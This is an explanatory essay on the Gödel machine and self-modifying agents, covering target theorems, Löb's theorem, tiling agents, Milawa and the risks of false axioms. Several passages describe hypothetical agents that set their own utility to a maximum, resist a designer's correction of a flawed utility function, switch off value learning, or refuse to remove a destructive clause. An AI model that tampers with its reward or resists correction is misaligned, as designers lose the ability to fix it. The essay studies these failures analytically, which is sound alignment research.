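In his answers to frequent questions, Schmidhuber addresses the worry that the target theorem seems to concern only the first self-change, so later ones could be destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful, by the present utility function, for all the future changes it makes possible. For the same reason, the machine does not need a further level that learns how to learn, another that improves that one, and so on. Any proof of a target theorem, he writes, shows that the change is good for all further self-modifications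 it affects, so all these "meta-levels" collapse into one. In the Serious Science lecture, he calls this the main point of the self-referential setup.

The answer is right about what the theorem covers. If the successor later ruins itself, this lowers V_u(p′), and a machine whose axioms describe it correctly must account for that.

However, the theorem only compares two totals, so it doesn't require each later change to be good. In the example of the courier and the proxy that rewards short stops, suppose A proves that the successor will improve itself k steps after t₁ and discover that a stop takes no time if the robot drives past the house. From then on it delivers nothing. Its total by the old u is 2(k − 5), since the first 5 steps go to installing the proxy. If the discovery comes after 30 steps, the total is 50 and the proxy fails the test. If it comes after 66 steps, the total is 122,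 which exceeds 120, so the machine installs the proxy even though it has proved that its successor will stop delivering parcels. That total already accounts for the destructive rewrite, but the earlier gains outweigh the loss.

To prove a target theorem, a proof technique has to show that a lower bound on V_u(p′) exceeds an upper bound on V_u(p), or compare the two values some other way. For V_u(p′), it has to derive the exact text that switchprog will leave in memory, which follows from the hardware axioms. It also has to establish how the successor will act in the world and what reward the old axioms assign to those actions, and account somehow for every rewrite the successor might make later.

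The technique doesn't always require that last task. The lever-pressing loop has no proof searcher, so it will never rewrite itself. In other cases, such as the 66-step one, a successor is certain to earn more than p could before it has time for another rewrite, so later changes don't matter unless they bring negative reward.

A small speed-up allows a neater proof. If p′ differs from p only in having one faster subroutine, the proof can match the two futures step by step and show that p′ does everything p would have done, only sooner. It doesn't have to identify the later rewrites p would have made or show that they are good. It must still allow for programs that read the clock, which may behave differently when they run earlier. Even so, Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones, and he expects that a machine will usually speed up parts of its proof searcher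 instead of abandoning the search.

Matching stops working when the utility function changes in substance. The successor's searcher now looks for theorems about u′, so it will find different rewrites than p would have. If u′ provably equals u in every state, the proof can translate each new target theorem back into an old one. If u′ is only a proxy, the proof must show that nothing the successor does to raise u′ will reduce the old reward too much. This is a far stronger claim than that the proxy works well today. Short stops may go with delivered parcels under a clumsy planner but not under a brilliant one, and the successor's searcher is meant to produce better planners.

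The machine could also try to prove in general that every rewrite its successor makes will be good, on the grounds that the successor only makes changes it has proved useful. This requires the machine to assume that whatever its successor proves is true, which raises a logical difficulty even if u stays the same.

### Three ways for an agent to value its future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and showed that it fails for some kinds of agent. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. In a variant, the second part instead chooses the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent can make any such change at any step without penalty,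 which deliberately overstates what a real machine could do. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

They define three value functions, each of which gives the value at step t of taking an action:

$$Q^{hedonistic} = E_{ig}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$Q^{ignorant} = E_{ig}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

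$$Q^{realistic} = E_{re}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

Here h_k is the history up to step k, leaving out the self-modifications, u_t is the agent's present utility function, and u_{k+1} is the one it will have after step k. E_ig is the expectation if the present policy keeps choosing the actions, whatever the agent does to itself. E_re is the expectation if each modification takes effect, so that the modified agent chooses the actions. The last column of the table applies each definition to the bogus function from the 100-step example, without discounting.

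| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that it assumes will act | Value of installing the bogus function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | The present one | 95,000 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | No different from keeping u, apart from the time it takes |
| Realistic | The present one | The modified one | 0 |

A hedonistic agent does best by choosing a utility function that always returns 1. This gives it a total of 1/(1 − γ), the most the model allows, whatever it does. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its modified self will act. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent sends the command and from then on only needs to make sure that no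 one restores the old function. They warn that such an agent could end up caring only about its own survival.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself. It assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify it, because it assumes that modifying itself won't change its future behaviour. It might therefore damage its own circuits or install a terrible policy by accident.

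Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. If its initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function, u₁. The proof, by induction, supposes that the agent considers a new policy that would act badly after some particular input. Because the agent gives every input at least a small probability, the new policy has a strictly lower expected u₁ than the present one, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The realistic chess player doesn't use the command because its future self would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", given how they define the value function. Much the same is true of Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem.

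Hibbard had proved an earlier version for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain. The 2016 theorem allows the agent to break ties in any way, which corresponds to "≥" instead of ">" in the target theorem. The agent may still adopt a policy that acts badly in situations its actions will never bring about. This is like the "0110" clause, but a Gödel machine has more room for such clauses. Its axioms can rule out an input altogether, which the agents in the theorem never do.

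### Where the Gödel machine fits

Everitt and colleagues cite the Gödel machine as an example of an agent with direct access to its own code, but they don't assign it to one of their three types. Its rewrites are realistic because the target theorem uses the present u on both sides and the hardware axioms describe what the successor will do, not what p would have done in its place. A hedonistic Gödel machine would need a target theorem with u′ on the left, and an ignorant one would need axioms that omitted the effect of switchprog on later behaviour.

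The 2016 theorem doesn't directly apply to a Gödel machine, because it assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and can calculate expected values without using time or computing power. A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver that may be poor, and it can act only on what it has time to prove. Everitt and colleagues also count it as self-modification when a humanoid robot plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, or when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. In a Gödel machine, the problem solver's ordinary outputs could cause either event without a target theorem. If the designers chose a hedonistic or ignorant learning algorithm as the problem solver, the machine would use a realistic rule only for rewrites based on a target theorem.

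The theorem also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the next input depend on which modifications it has made. This excludes most of Omohundro's exceptions. The first condition fails if the utility function refers to itself. The second fails if a marketer pays the agent to adopt a new goal, or if a rival backs off after reading its code. Omohundro's exception for saving storage doesn't arise, because the agent has unlimited computing resources. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. A Gödel machine doesn't need this assumption, because its environment axioms can describe how others react to its code. That makes it more general, but it also means the machine can prove that it would gain by accepting payment to change its utility function.

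Designers could try to prevent all this by writing a penalty for self-modification into u, but Everitt and colleagues consider this unnecessary for realistic agents. It would also be hard to word the penalty so that it still allowed harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program with the same behaviour, which are the changes Schmidhuber wanted the machine to make.

Under the realistic value function, an agent that explores by occasionally trying random actions usually lowers its expected utility, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring, even if its picture of the world is wrong. Schmidhuber is more optimistic, since a Gödel machine could prove that an experiment raises expected utility, even if the result later turns out to change nothing. But the machine will run only the experiments that seem worthwhile under its current axioms. A similar problem arises if the utility function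 is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want. Every later change is a loss under the current function, so the agent has a reason to switch off the learning.

The same reasoning applies when the designers have made a mistake. Suppose they wrote utility axioms that count every parcel, then notice that the robot is throwing fragile ones over fences. They offer the machine a switchprog that would count only undamaged parcels. The successor would drive more carefully and deliver fewer parcels. The correction therefore scores lower under the present u, so the target theorem for it is false and the machine will keep throwing parcels.

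## Why stronger axioms or a new proof checker are hard to approve

If a Gödel machine adds to its axiom system A only theorems that A already proves, its successor can prove nothing new. A stronger successor uses axioms A′ that A cannot derive, or a proof checker that accepts proofs the old one would reject. Before the machine can install this successor, A must prove that it will earn more than p, even though it will go on to rewrite itself based on proofs in A′. A natural proof would show that the successor makes only rewrites it has proved useful, and that whatever it proves useful is useful. The first claim follows from the successor's code, but the second is a general statement of trust in A′, which two theorems of logic prevent a consistent A from proving.

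### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

□_A φ stands for the statement "A proves φ". Checking a proof is a computation on strings of symbols, so A can express this statement and prove things about it. A ⊢ φ means that A does prove φ, and A ⊬ φ means that it doesn't. Both theorems hold for any system that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

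$$\text{if } A \text{ is consistent, then } A \nvdash \neg\Box_A(0=1)$$

Here 0 = 1 stands for any contradiction. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

$$\text{if } A \vdash \Box_A\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } A \vdash \varphi$$

Someone who believes that A is sound will accept "if A proves φ, then φ" for every φ, including statements that A can't prove or disprove. By Löb's theorem, A proves this implication only when it proves φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1, because "if A proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that A never proves 0 = 1.

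Löb's proof uses a statement ψ that refers to its own provability, much as the two-line Python program contains its own text. A proves that ψ is equivalent to "if A proves ψ, then φ". Suppose A ⊢ □_A φ → φ.

1. If A proves ψ, it also proves "A proves ψ", because it can check the proof. Together, ψ and "A proves ψ" give φ. A can carry out this reasoning, so A ⊢ □_A ψ → □_A φ.
2. Adding the supposition gives A ⊢ □_A ψ → φ.
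3. This implication is equivalent to ψ, so A ⊢ ψ.
4. Since A has now proved ψ, A ⊢ □_A ψ, and step 2 gives A ⊢ φ.

### From trust to contradiction

Suppose A′ is A plus some new axioms, and A proves the general statement of trust, □_A′ φ → φ, for every φ.

1. A′ contains A, so A′ proves the trust statement too: A′ ⊢ □_A′ φ → φ.
2. Löb's theorem, applied to A′, gives A′ ⊢ φ.
3. The proof of φ in A′ is a finite string, and A can check it line by line, so A ⊢ □_A′ φ.
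4. A also proves □_A′ φ → φ, so A ⊢ φ.

Since φ could be any statement, A proves everything, including 0 = 1 and every target theorem.

Limiting the trust to target theorems doesn't help, because the four steps apply to each φ separately. If A proved, for every rewrite, that the rewrite is useful whenever A′ proves it useful, then A would prove every rewrite useful, including the one that installs the bogus utility function and leaves the courier robot idle.

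The derivation also covers a new checker that accepts all the old proofs and some others, as long as the successor can still apply the usual rules of inference to the statements the checker accepts. Those statements then take the place of A′. But step 1 fails if A′ lacks some of A's axioms, and a system can prove that a sufficiently weaker one is sound. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that elementary arithmetic is sound.

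### A successor that keeps the same axioms

The four steps still work when A′ is A itself. So the difficulty arises even if the successor keeps every axiom and every line of check(), whenever the argument for approving it relies on proofs the successor hasn't found yet.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle. Its "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which can approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into Löb's theorem.

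Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show where the proof breaks down. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, a clever component that the designers don't fully trust. The suggester can replace the fallback with another action only by supplying a proof that the other action has at least as high an expected utility. Suppose it proposes building a successor with the same design. The proof needs three premises:

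- The value of building the successor is the average value of what the successor will do, taken over everything it might observe.
- The successor's fallback is at least as good as the present agent's.
- The successor never does worse than its own fallback.

The first two premises concern the world and the particular successor. The third requires the trust statement. The successor either uses its fallback or has a proof that something else is at least as good, and the trust statement is needed to conclude from that proof that the alternative really is at least as good. If the agent's axioms include the trust statement for proofs from those same axioms, they also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the new fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies.

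They conclude that a Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when it tries to rewrite itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. In an interview with MIRI, Steunebrink, who was trying to build a Gödel machine, also listed the implications of Löb's theorem among the possible theoretical hurdles.

Even a small speed-up of the proof searcher has this problem, so the step-by-step matching of two futures needs a qualification. Doing what p would have done, but sooner, is an improvement only if it was worth doing. For example, halving the courier's wait for the next rewrite raises its total from 120 units to 145 only if that rewrite doubles its earnings. If A proves something false and the rewrite stops all deliveries, the total falls from 70 to 35. To approve the change, the machine has to prove in A that the second case won't happen. It could trace the search far enough to see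 which rewrite the search would find, but then it could consider making that rewrite now. Schmidhuber suggests that the usefulness of such a speed-up may be easy to prove, but he doesn't show how a proof in A would rule out the bad case.

Fallenstein and Soares find a further problem on the other side of the target theorem, which is the value of continuing with p. A can't prove that A is consistent, so it can't rule out that p will find a contradiction and use it to "prove" a rewrite useful. That rewrite might, by luck, be the best one possible. They argue that the machine therefore can't prove that any action is strictly better than staying as it is.

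This conclusion is too strong if the machine can bound p's future in another way. In the courier example, A proves that any later rewrite takes at least 5 steps to install and then earns at most 2 units per step. This bound alone doesn't rule out that p starts on a perfect rewrite at once and earns 190 units. The proxy that rewards short stops also earns 190, so a strict target theorem for it would fail. But A also proves, by following the search, that p will find no useful rewrite in the next 70 steps. If A can show in the same way that p will make no rewrite at all in those steps, then p earns at most 120 units even if A is inconsistent. That is less than the proxy's 190, so the proxy passes.

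### Too much trust: the procrastination paradox

Removing the obstacle by giving the agent more trust in its future reasoning can also go wrong, in a way that doesn't depend on the details of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is for a certain button to be pressed at some point, by anyone or anything. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

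With ZFC as its axioms, the agent can't prove that its later arguments are trustworthy, so it can't justify waiting and it presses the button. In this case the Löbian obstacle gives the right result, and a good solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. (The paradox needs an agent with no last step. One that knows it will stop at step T can put the task off only until T.)

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to get around the obstacle suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of notes building on work from 2025, studies an agent that chooses by expected utility and relaxes the assumption that it knows exactly which action its future self will find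 best. If the error in this knowledge is at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than leaving things alone. If ε is 3 units, an apparent gain of 2 units may be entirely due to error. The notes don't claim that such an agent will tile, which would require the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learns and the bound to hold in every situation that a self-modification could lead to.

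### Approval by predicting what the successor does

Löb's theorem rules out the general argument for trusting a successor, but a target theorem only compares two totals. A may be able to prove which is larger without proving whether the successor's theorems are true.

According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property. Read strictly, the theorem suggests that only trivial improvements are provable, but Schmidhuber replies that it concerns infinite domains, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life.

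That reply partly carries over to Löb's theorem. For any fixed length N, A proves "if A has a proof of φ with at most N symbols, then φ". If such a proof exists, A proves φ, and if not, A can prove that there is none by checking every string of up to N symbols. Checking them all is infeasible in practice, since even an alphabet of two symbols gives about 10^30 strings of length 100. A finite life therefore makes many more target theorems provable in principle, but the machine must also find the proofs before its time runs out.

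Direct prediction works best for a short successor in a predictable environment. Suppose A′ adds an arithmetical axiom that A can't derive but that shortens proofs about delivery routes. The successor takes 5 steps to install, which leaves 95. A follows the successor's code through all 95 steps and finds that it:

- earns 1 unit per step for 20 steps while its searcher finds a proof in A′,
- spends 5 steps installing the rewrite that this proof supports, and
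- earns 2 units per step for the last 70 steps.

The total is 160 units, and p would earn at most 120, so the target theorem is provable. The proof uses A's hardware axioms to derive what the successor would do and its environment axioms to derive what that would earn, without establishing whether the new axiom is true.

A trace like this takes a lot of computation. If A needs ten steps of proof search for each step of the successor, tracing 95 steps takes 950, and the machine has to finish before t₁. At that rate, even if the machine spent all its time before t₁ on the trace, it could cover the successor's whole future only if t₁ fell in the last eleventh of the machine's life. Unpredictable inputs add more work. If the successor reads 20 bits that A can't predict, a full trace may have to cover 2^20, or about a million, different futures.

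The loop that only presses a lever repeats the same action, so A can prove by induction what the loop does in general, without following every press.

The method fails for the successors that a self-improving machine would most want, those that find proofs much faster than it can. Suppose the successor needs 10 steps for a search that takes p 1,000. To see which rewrites the successor will find in its first 1,000 steps, p would need about 100,000 steps. If p had a quick way to find them, it could make those rewrites itself. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, examine how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent later versions of itself. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat them without predicting a single move, but the prediction relies on general confidence in the grandmaster's moves. A can't prove that the corresponding confidence in a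 successor's proofs is justified.

### Approval by limiting the damage

A machine with axioms A can sometimes approve a successor whose proofs it can't predict if it can show that bad proofs would do little harm. Suppose the courier's successor uses A′ only to suggest delivery routes. Before the successor follows a suggestion, a short routine adds up the lengths of the roads and keeps the known route unless the new one is shorter. The machine can prove from A exactly how this routine behaves. Even if A′ is inconsistent and leads to absurd suggestions, the successor loses only the time spent checking them.

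If the successor spends one-twentieth of its time checking, and the same rewrite installs a planner that provably earns 2 units per step on the known route, the successor earns at least 1.9 units per step. Over 95 steps it earns at least 180.5 units, well above 120, so the rewrite passes. Here A′ has the same role as the suggester in the model by Fallenstein and Soares.

This works because adding up road lengths is a quick and reliable test of a route. A rewrite of p has no comparable test, since its value depends on everything the new program will do for the rest of the machine's life. Schmidhuber uses proofs because trying out a rewrite to see how well it does could take that entire life. If the successor uses A′ to approve rewrites of itself, a short routine can't catch the bad ones, so the machine has to use A to predict them or to find some other limit on the harm they can do.

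### False axioms that pay

The target theorem is about a rewrite's consequences, so A can also approve an axiom that it can prove false. Suppose A proves that each delivery stop takes either 2 or 3 steps, and a candidate A′ replaces this with the axiom that every stop takes exactly 3. The false axiom simplifies planning because the successor no longer has to consider different combinations of stop times. Its plans allow enough time for every stop, so they never fail, though the courier occasionally waits at a door. If the successor still earns 1.8 units per step after a 5-step installation, its total is 171 units and the rewrite passes.

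The axiom could do harm later. If the successor times a stop, finds that it took 2 steps and records this as a theorem, the theorem contradicts its axioms, and it can then prove any rewrite useful. A therefore has to show that this won't happen in the remaining 95 steps, or that it will happen too late to cancel the gain. The target theorem doesn't otherwise require the axiom to be true.

The machine will reject even a true and useful new axiom if it can't prove from A what adding the axiom would lead to. One example is the statement that A is consistent. If A is sound, this statement is true, and adding it would give the successor a stronger system that is also sound. But the machine can't prove from A that the addition is safe in general, so it can add the statement only if it can work out the consequences in some other way.

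### Climbing to stronger systems

Logicians have studied how to strengthen a system step by step since Turing (1938), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, his doctoral dissertation. The first scheme to consider, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998), adds to each system the statement that it is consistent:

$$A_0 = A, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \neg\Box_{A_n}(0=1)$$

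A stage labelled ω follows all the finite stages and combines them. The process continues with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, through the infinite numbers called ordinals.

Turing proved that every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" is provable in some system at stage ω + 1. The proof uses the fact that an infinite stage needs a program that lists the stages below it, and that different programs can describe the same stage. For a given statement, one can write a program that describes a genuine stage only if the statement is true. Recognising the right program is then as hard as finding out whether the statement is true, so the theorem doesn't provide a way around incompleteness.

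In 1962, Solomon Feferman added a stronger statement at each stage, that if the previous system proves a claim about each number, then the claim is true of every number. He showed that suitable sequences of systems built this way prove every true statement of arithmetic. His result has the same limitation, because it doesn't give a mechanical way to pick the right sequence.

A Gödel machine can't use either scheme to approve its next set of axioms. The step from A₀ to A₁ requires confidence in A₀, but A₀ would itself have to supply the proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions*, if the starting axioms are true, then so is every system at a genuine stage, but proving this requires a sufficiently strong outside theory. The designers could accept that theory and install a higher stage from the beginning, but the machine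 could not reach that stage just by trusting A.

### Descending to weaker systems

The machine can approve successors that use weaker axioms. In a partial solution that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, A₀ is ZFC and each A_{n+1} adds to A_n, in Feferman's way, the assumption that whatever A_n proves is true. A machine that starts with A₇ can therefore approve a successor that uses A₆, which can approve one that uses A₅. After seven such rewrites the machine is left with ZFC, and this kind of argument can't justify another rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this particularly satisfactory.

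The objection is less serious for Schmidhuber's machine than for an agent that never stops. A machine that lives for T steps can rewrite itself at most T times, so designers who know T could start it high enough. Rewrites that the machine approves by direct prediction don't use up a stage. But each descent leaves the successor with weaker axioms, and the value of carrying on with p still has to be bounded without trusting p's own system. The designers also have to assume that the top system is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares derive its consistency from ZFC plus the axiom that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a certain kind of very large infinite set.

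Starting at an infinite stage only delays the end. A machine at stage ω can choose any finite stage when it first rewrites itself. If it chooses the millionth, it has a million descents left. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the machine reaches the bottom from any starting point.

Fallenstein found a different sequence that never reaches a bottom. In it, each system A_n proves a limited form of trust in the next one:

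$$A_n \vdash \forall k\, \left(\Box_{A_{n+1}}\varphi(k) \rightarrow \varphi(k)\right)$$

The statement φ(k) must have the form "for every ℓ, a certain mechanical test succeeds", such as "at every time ℓ, the machine has not destroyed the world". Because the numbering goes up, a machine can keep approving successors indefinitely. All the systems in the sequence are sound, but the derivation above shows that a successor's system A_{n+1} still can't contain all of its predecessor's system A_n.

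Fallenstein and Soares show how to put the target theorem in the required form for an agent that has no last step and gives later rewards less and less weight. At every cut-off time, the new plan's rewards so far, plus the most it could still earn, must be at least as large as the fallback's rewards up to any time. If the agent's utilities and discount factors are computable, it can check each case by calculation. This form lets the agent justify an unlimited series of rewrites, but only with the relaxed "at least as good" version of the theorem, and the agent's designers have to accept from outside that the systems are sound. Fallenstein and Soares still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

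### Milawa: a new checker for the same logic

Replacing the proof checker is easier if the new one only has to prove the same things with less work. The theorem prover *Milawa* does this. It starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it with a series of more powerful ones, each approved by the one before.

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain that later proof checkers are useful because they accept larger steps. The first checker accepts only proofs written out in full, which quickly become enormous. The proof file for a simple lemma, that any member of a list is smaller than the list, contains about 4.7 million pairs of data. The second checker handles rules of propositional logic in a single step, the tenth can rewrite expressions under conditions, and the eleventh accepts whole proof tactics.

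Milawa has a command called switch that installs a new checker. Before the system carries it out, the user must prove a "fidelity claim" about the new checker, which in simplified form is

$$\Box_{new}\,\varphi \rightarrow \Box_{first}\,\varphi$$

Whenever a new checker accepts a proof of φ, there must also be a full proof of φ that the first checker would accept. The current checker verifies the proof of this claim. After a series of such replacements, the system can accept much shorter proofs, but it still can't prove anything that the first checker's logic couldn't.

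The fidelity claim avoids the Löbian obstacle because it has □_first φ on the right, where the trust statement has φ. It means only that the old logic already proves whatever the new checker accepts, not that whatever the checker accepts is true. A Gödel machine could prove such a claim about a new check() without any general trust in A.

The fidelity claim isn't enough to prove a target theorem, however. A checker that rejects every proof also satisfies it, since it never accepts anything that the first checker wouldn't, and a machine that installed such a checker would never rewrite itself again. Even for a faithful and faster checker, A must still prove that finding the same rewrites sooner raises utility. The method also can't add a substantive new axiom, because the fidelity claim is false if A′ proves something that A doesn't.

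Each checker in Milawa's chain of approvals is only as reliable as the first, so the chain also depends on trusting the first checker for other reasons. The *Milawa* project originally relied on that checker being short enough for mathematicians to verify by reading and discussing it. Davis and Myreen replaced most of this human review with formal proof, using a separate theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel implements the logic faithfully, and that the 8,200 lines of machine code beneath the kernel run it correctly. By Gödel's theorem, Milawa could not have proved its own logic sound. Their result relies instead on HOL4, on an unverified 200-line C program, and on the physical processor matching their model of it.

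## What the proofs rest on after the axioms have changed

After a few rewrites, a Gödel machine may be using axioms and a proof checker that its designers never saw. It made each change because of a proof from the axioms it had at the time, going back to the original axioms in p(1). These proofs all depend on three things that none of them can establish: the first axioms are true, the first check() accepts only valid proofs, and the hardware behaves as the hardware axioms describe. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem assumes less, because it requires the axioms to be consistent but not necessarily true.

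### From A₁ to A₃

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be successive programs with axiom systems A₁, A₂ and A₃. A proof in A₁ justified the switch to p₂, and a proof in A₂ justified the switch to p₃. Now p₃ proves in A₃ that it should switch to p₄. Why should anyone believe this last theorem?

The answer is simplest if each system proves all the axioms of the next one:

1. A₁ is sound.
2. If Aₙ is sound and proves every axiom of Aₙ₊₁, those axioms are true. With the same rules of inference, Aₙ₊₁ is then sound too.
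3. Every system in the chain is therefore sound, and every target theorem proved along the way is true.

If "sound" is replaced with "consistent" throughout, the second step still works, because Aₙ₊₁ proves nothing that Aₙ doesn't. But it then follows only that no system in the chain proves both a target theorem and its negation, so the theorem that makes the machine switch to p₄ could still be false.

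The second step fails if A₂ contains an axiom that A₁ can't derive. The machine may even have adopted an axiom that A₁ can disprove, such as that every delivery stop takes exactly 3 steps, because using it increases utility. In that case the proof in A₁ established only that p₂ would score higher than p₁ on the original utility function, after counting the effects of whatever p₂ and its successors go on to prove, true or false. If A₁ is sound, the first switch was worth making, but that is no reason to believe the theorem about p₄, which might be a mistake whose effect on utility the first proof already included.

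### When consistency is enough

Schmidhuber relies on consistency alone to get from "provably better" to "better". However, consistency only implies that if A proves a target theorem, it doesn't also prove the theorem's negation. The argument also needs A to prove the negation of every *false* target theorem, so that proving a false one would make A inconsistent.

The premise holds if the designers have specified everything: the contents of memory, a program that simulates the environment, and a life of exactly 100 steps. A computer could then find the number on each side of the target theorem by running the simulation and adding up the rewards. In *Back to Basics*, Smith (2009) explains why even Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system for adding and multiplying whole numbers, proves every correct calculation of this kind. If switching would earn 110 units and continuing would earn 120, any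 A that includes this arithmetic can prove that 110 is less than 120. If A also proved the opposite, it would be inconsistent. The calculation only has to exist; the machine doesn't have to carry it out, which may take far too long.

Consistency is also enough for claims that something will *never* happen in a fully specified computation. For example, if a program did write to the axiom block at step 5,000, A could prove this by following the program to that step. A consistent A therefore can't have proved that the program never does so. "A₂ is consistent" is a claim of this kind too, since it means that no proof in A₂ ever ends in 0 = 1. So if A₁ is consistent and proves that A₂ is consistent, then A₂ really is. (By Gödel's second theorem, A₂ can't then contain all of A₁.)

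Claims that something will *eventually* happen are different. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

This odd system proves that a program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic will find one and stop, though the program actually runs forever. For every particular number of steps, the system also proves that the program is still running. It never proves that the program stops at any particular step, so no contradiction appears. To exclude such cases, logicians use a stronger condition called 1-consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as requiring that a system prove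 no false statement of a simple existential form, such as "there is a step at which this program stops".

A machine with no last step could fail in this way. Suppose a courier robot's only reward is 1 unit for delivering a particular parcel, however long that takes. Its current program would deliver the parcel tomorrow. A candidate successor would deliver it only after finishing a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. If the courier's axioms include the odd system, A proves that the search will end and that the successor will earn 1 unit, the most that u allows. This proves the relaxed target theorem, the one with "≥", so the machine may switch. If it does, the parcel never arrives, even though A is consistent. If the optimality theorem is meant to cover machines with no last step, this is a counterexample to its relaxed form.

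This gap closes when the last step is known, because a finite calculation can check a claim such as "the search will end within 100 steps." But no calculation can determine whether a road is open or what a customer will type.

| Claim that A proves | Could A be consistent and the claim false? |
|---|---|
| This program earns more than 120 units in 100 steps of a fully specified simulation | No |
| This program, running without inputs, never writes to the axiom block | No |
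| This search will eventually end | Yes |
| The input will never read "0110" | Yes |

One possible defense of Schmidhuber's theorem is that u is an expected value under μ, the probability distribution given in the environment axioms. If the axioms specify μ completely, a theorem about u can be true of μ even if μ describes the world badly. On this reading, though, "globally optimal" means optimal in the world the axioms describe, which may differ from the real world where the courier works.

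The theorem is still in use. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it and devotes an appendix to transferring its guarantee to another framework for self-improvement. Even if the transfer works, it can't give that framework a stronger guarantee than the theorem's own.

### When the impossible input arrives

A false environment axiom can defeat the test that protects u even when every step of the proof is valid. Suppose the courier in the 100-step example installed the proxy with the extra clause, which pays 50 units per destroyed parcel once the input reads "0110". The rewrite passed the test, at 190 units against 120, because an environment axiom ruled out that input.

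Suppose "0110" does arrive, 25 steps after the switch, perhaps because a new model of doorbell sends a code that nobody had tested. Installation took the first 5 steps, and the successor earned 2 units in each of the next 20, so it has earned 40 units by the old u. In the remaining 75 steps, it can score 3,750 units by its own utility function if it destroys one parcel per step, but it earns nothing more by the old u. The old program would have earned 70 units in its first 70 steps alone.

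The successor won't remove the clause, because its new utility function counts removal as a great loss. Yet check() worked correctly, every line of the proof followed from the axioms, and the axiom about "0110" contradicted no other axiom. To find the problem, someone would have had to compare the axioms with how doorbells actually behave, not just with one another.

The old program's planner would have treated "0110" like any other input, so the axiom began to affect deliveries only when the machine used it to approve a rewrite. If a false axiom makes a good rewrite look bad, the machine keeps its old program, but if it makes a bad rewrite look good, the target theorem becomes provable and the machine runs the rewrite. The proof searcher searches for rewrites it can prove useful, so it will tend to find errors of the second kind.

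### When an observation contradicts an axiom

The arrival of "0110" causes another problem, which would have affected the old program too. A still contains the axiom that rules out this input, and a proof technique can use state2theorem to add what the machine has just read to the proof. The proof then contains both "the input read 0110 at this step" and "the input did not read 0110 at this step".

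In classical logic, two more lines are enough to prove any statement G. From the first statement, one may infer "the input read 0110, or G", since an "or" statement is true if either part is. The second statement rules out the first part, which leaves G. G can be the target theorem for any program, so the machine can now prove that it should install the bogus utility function that leaves the courier idle, or that it should fill p with zeros.

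This is likely to happen quickly, because Schmidhuber's search schedule favours short proof techniques, and a technique that reads the input, fetches one axiom and applies a couple of rules is very short. A genuine proof about the rest of the courier's life would be far longer. The searcher empties `proof` before each new technique, but any later technique can rebuild the contradiction as long as a copy of the input remains in memory.

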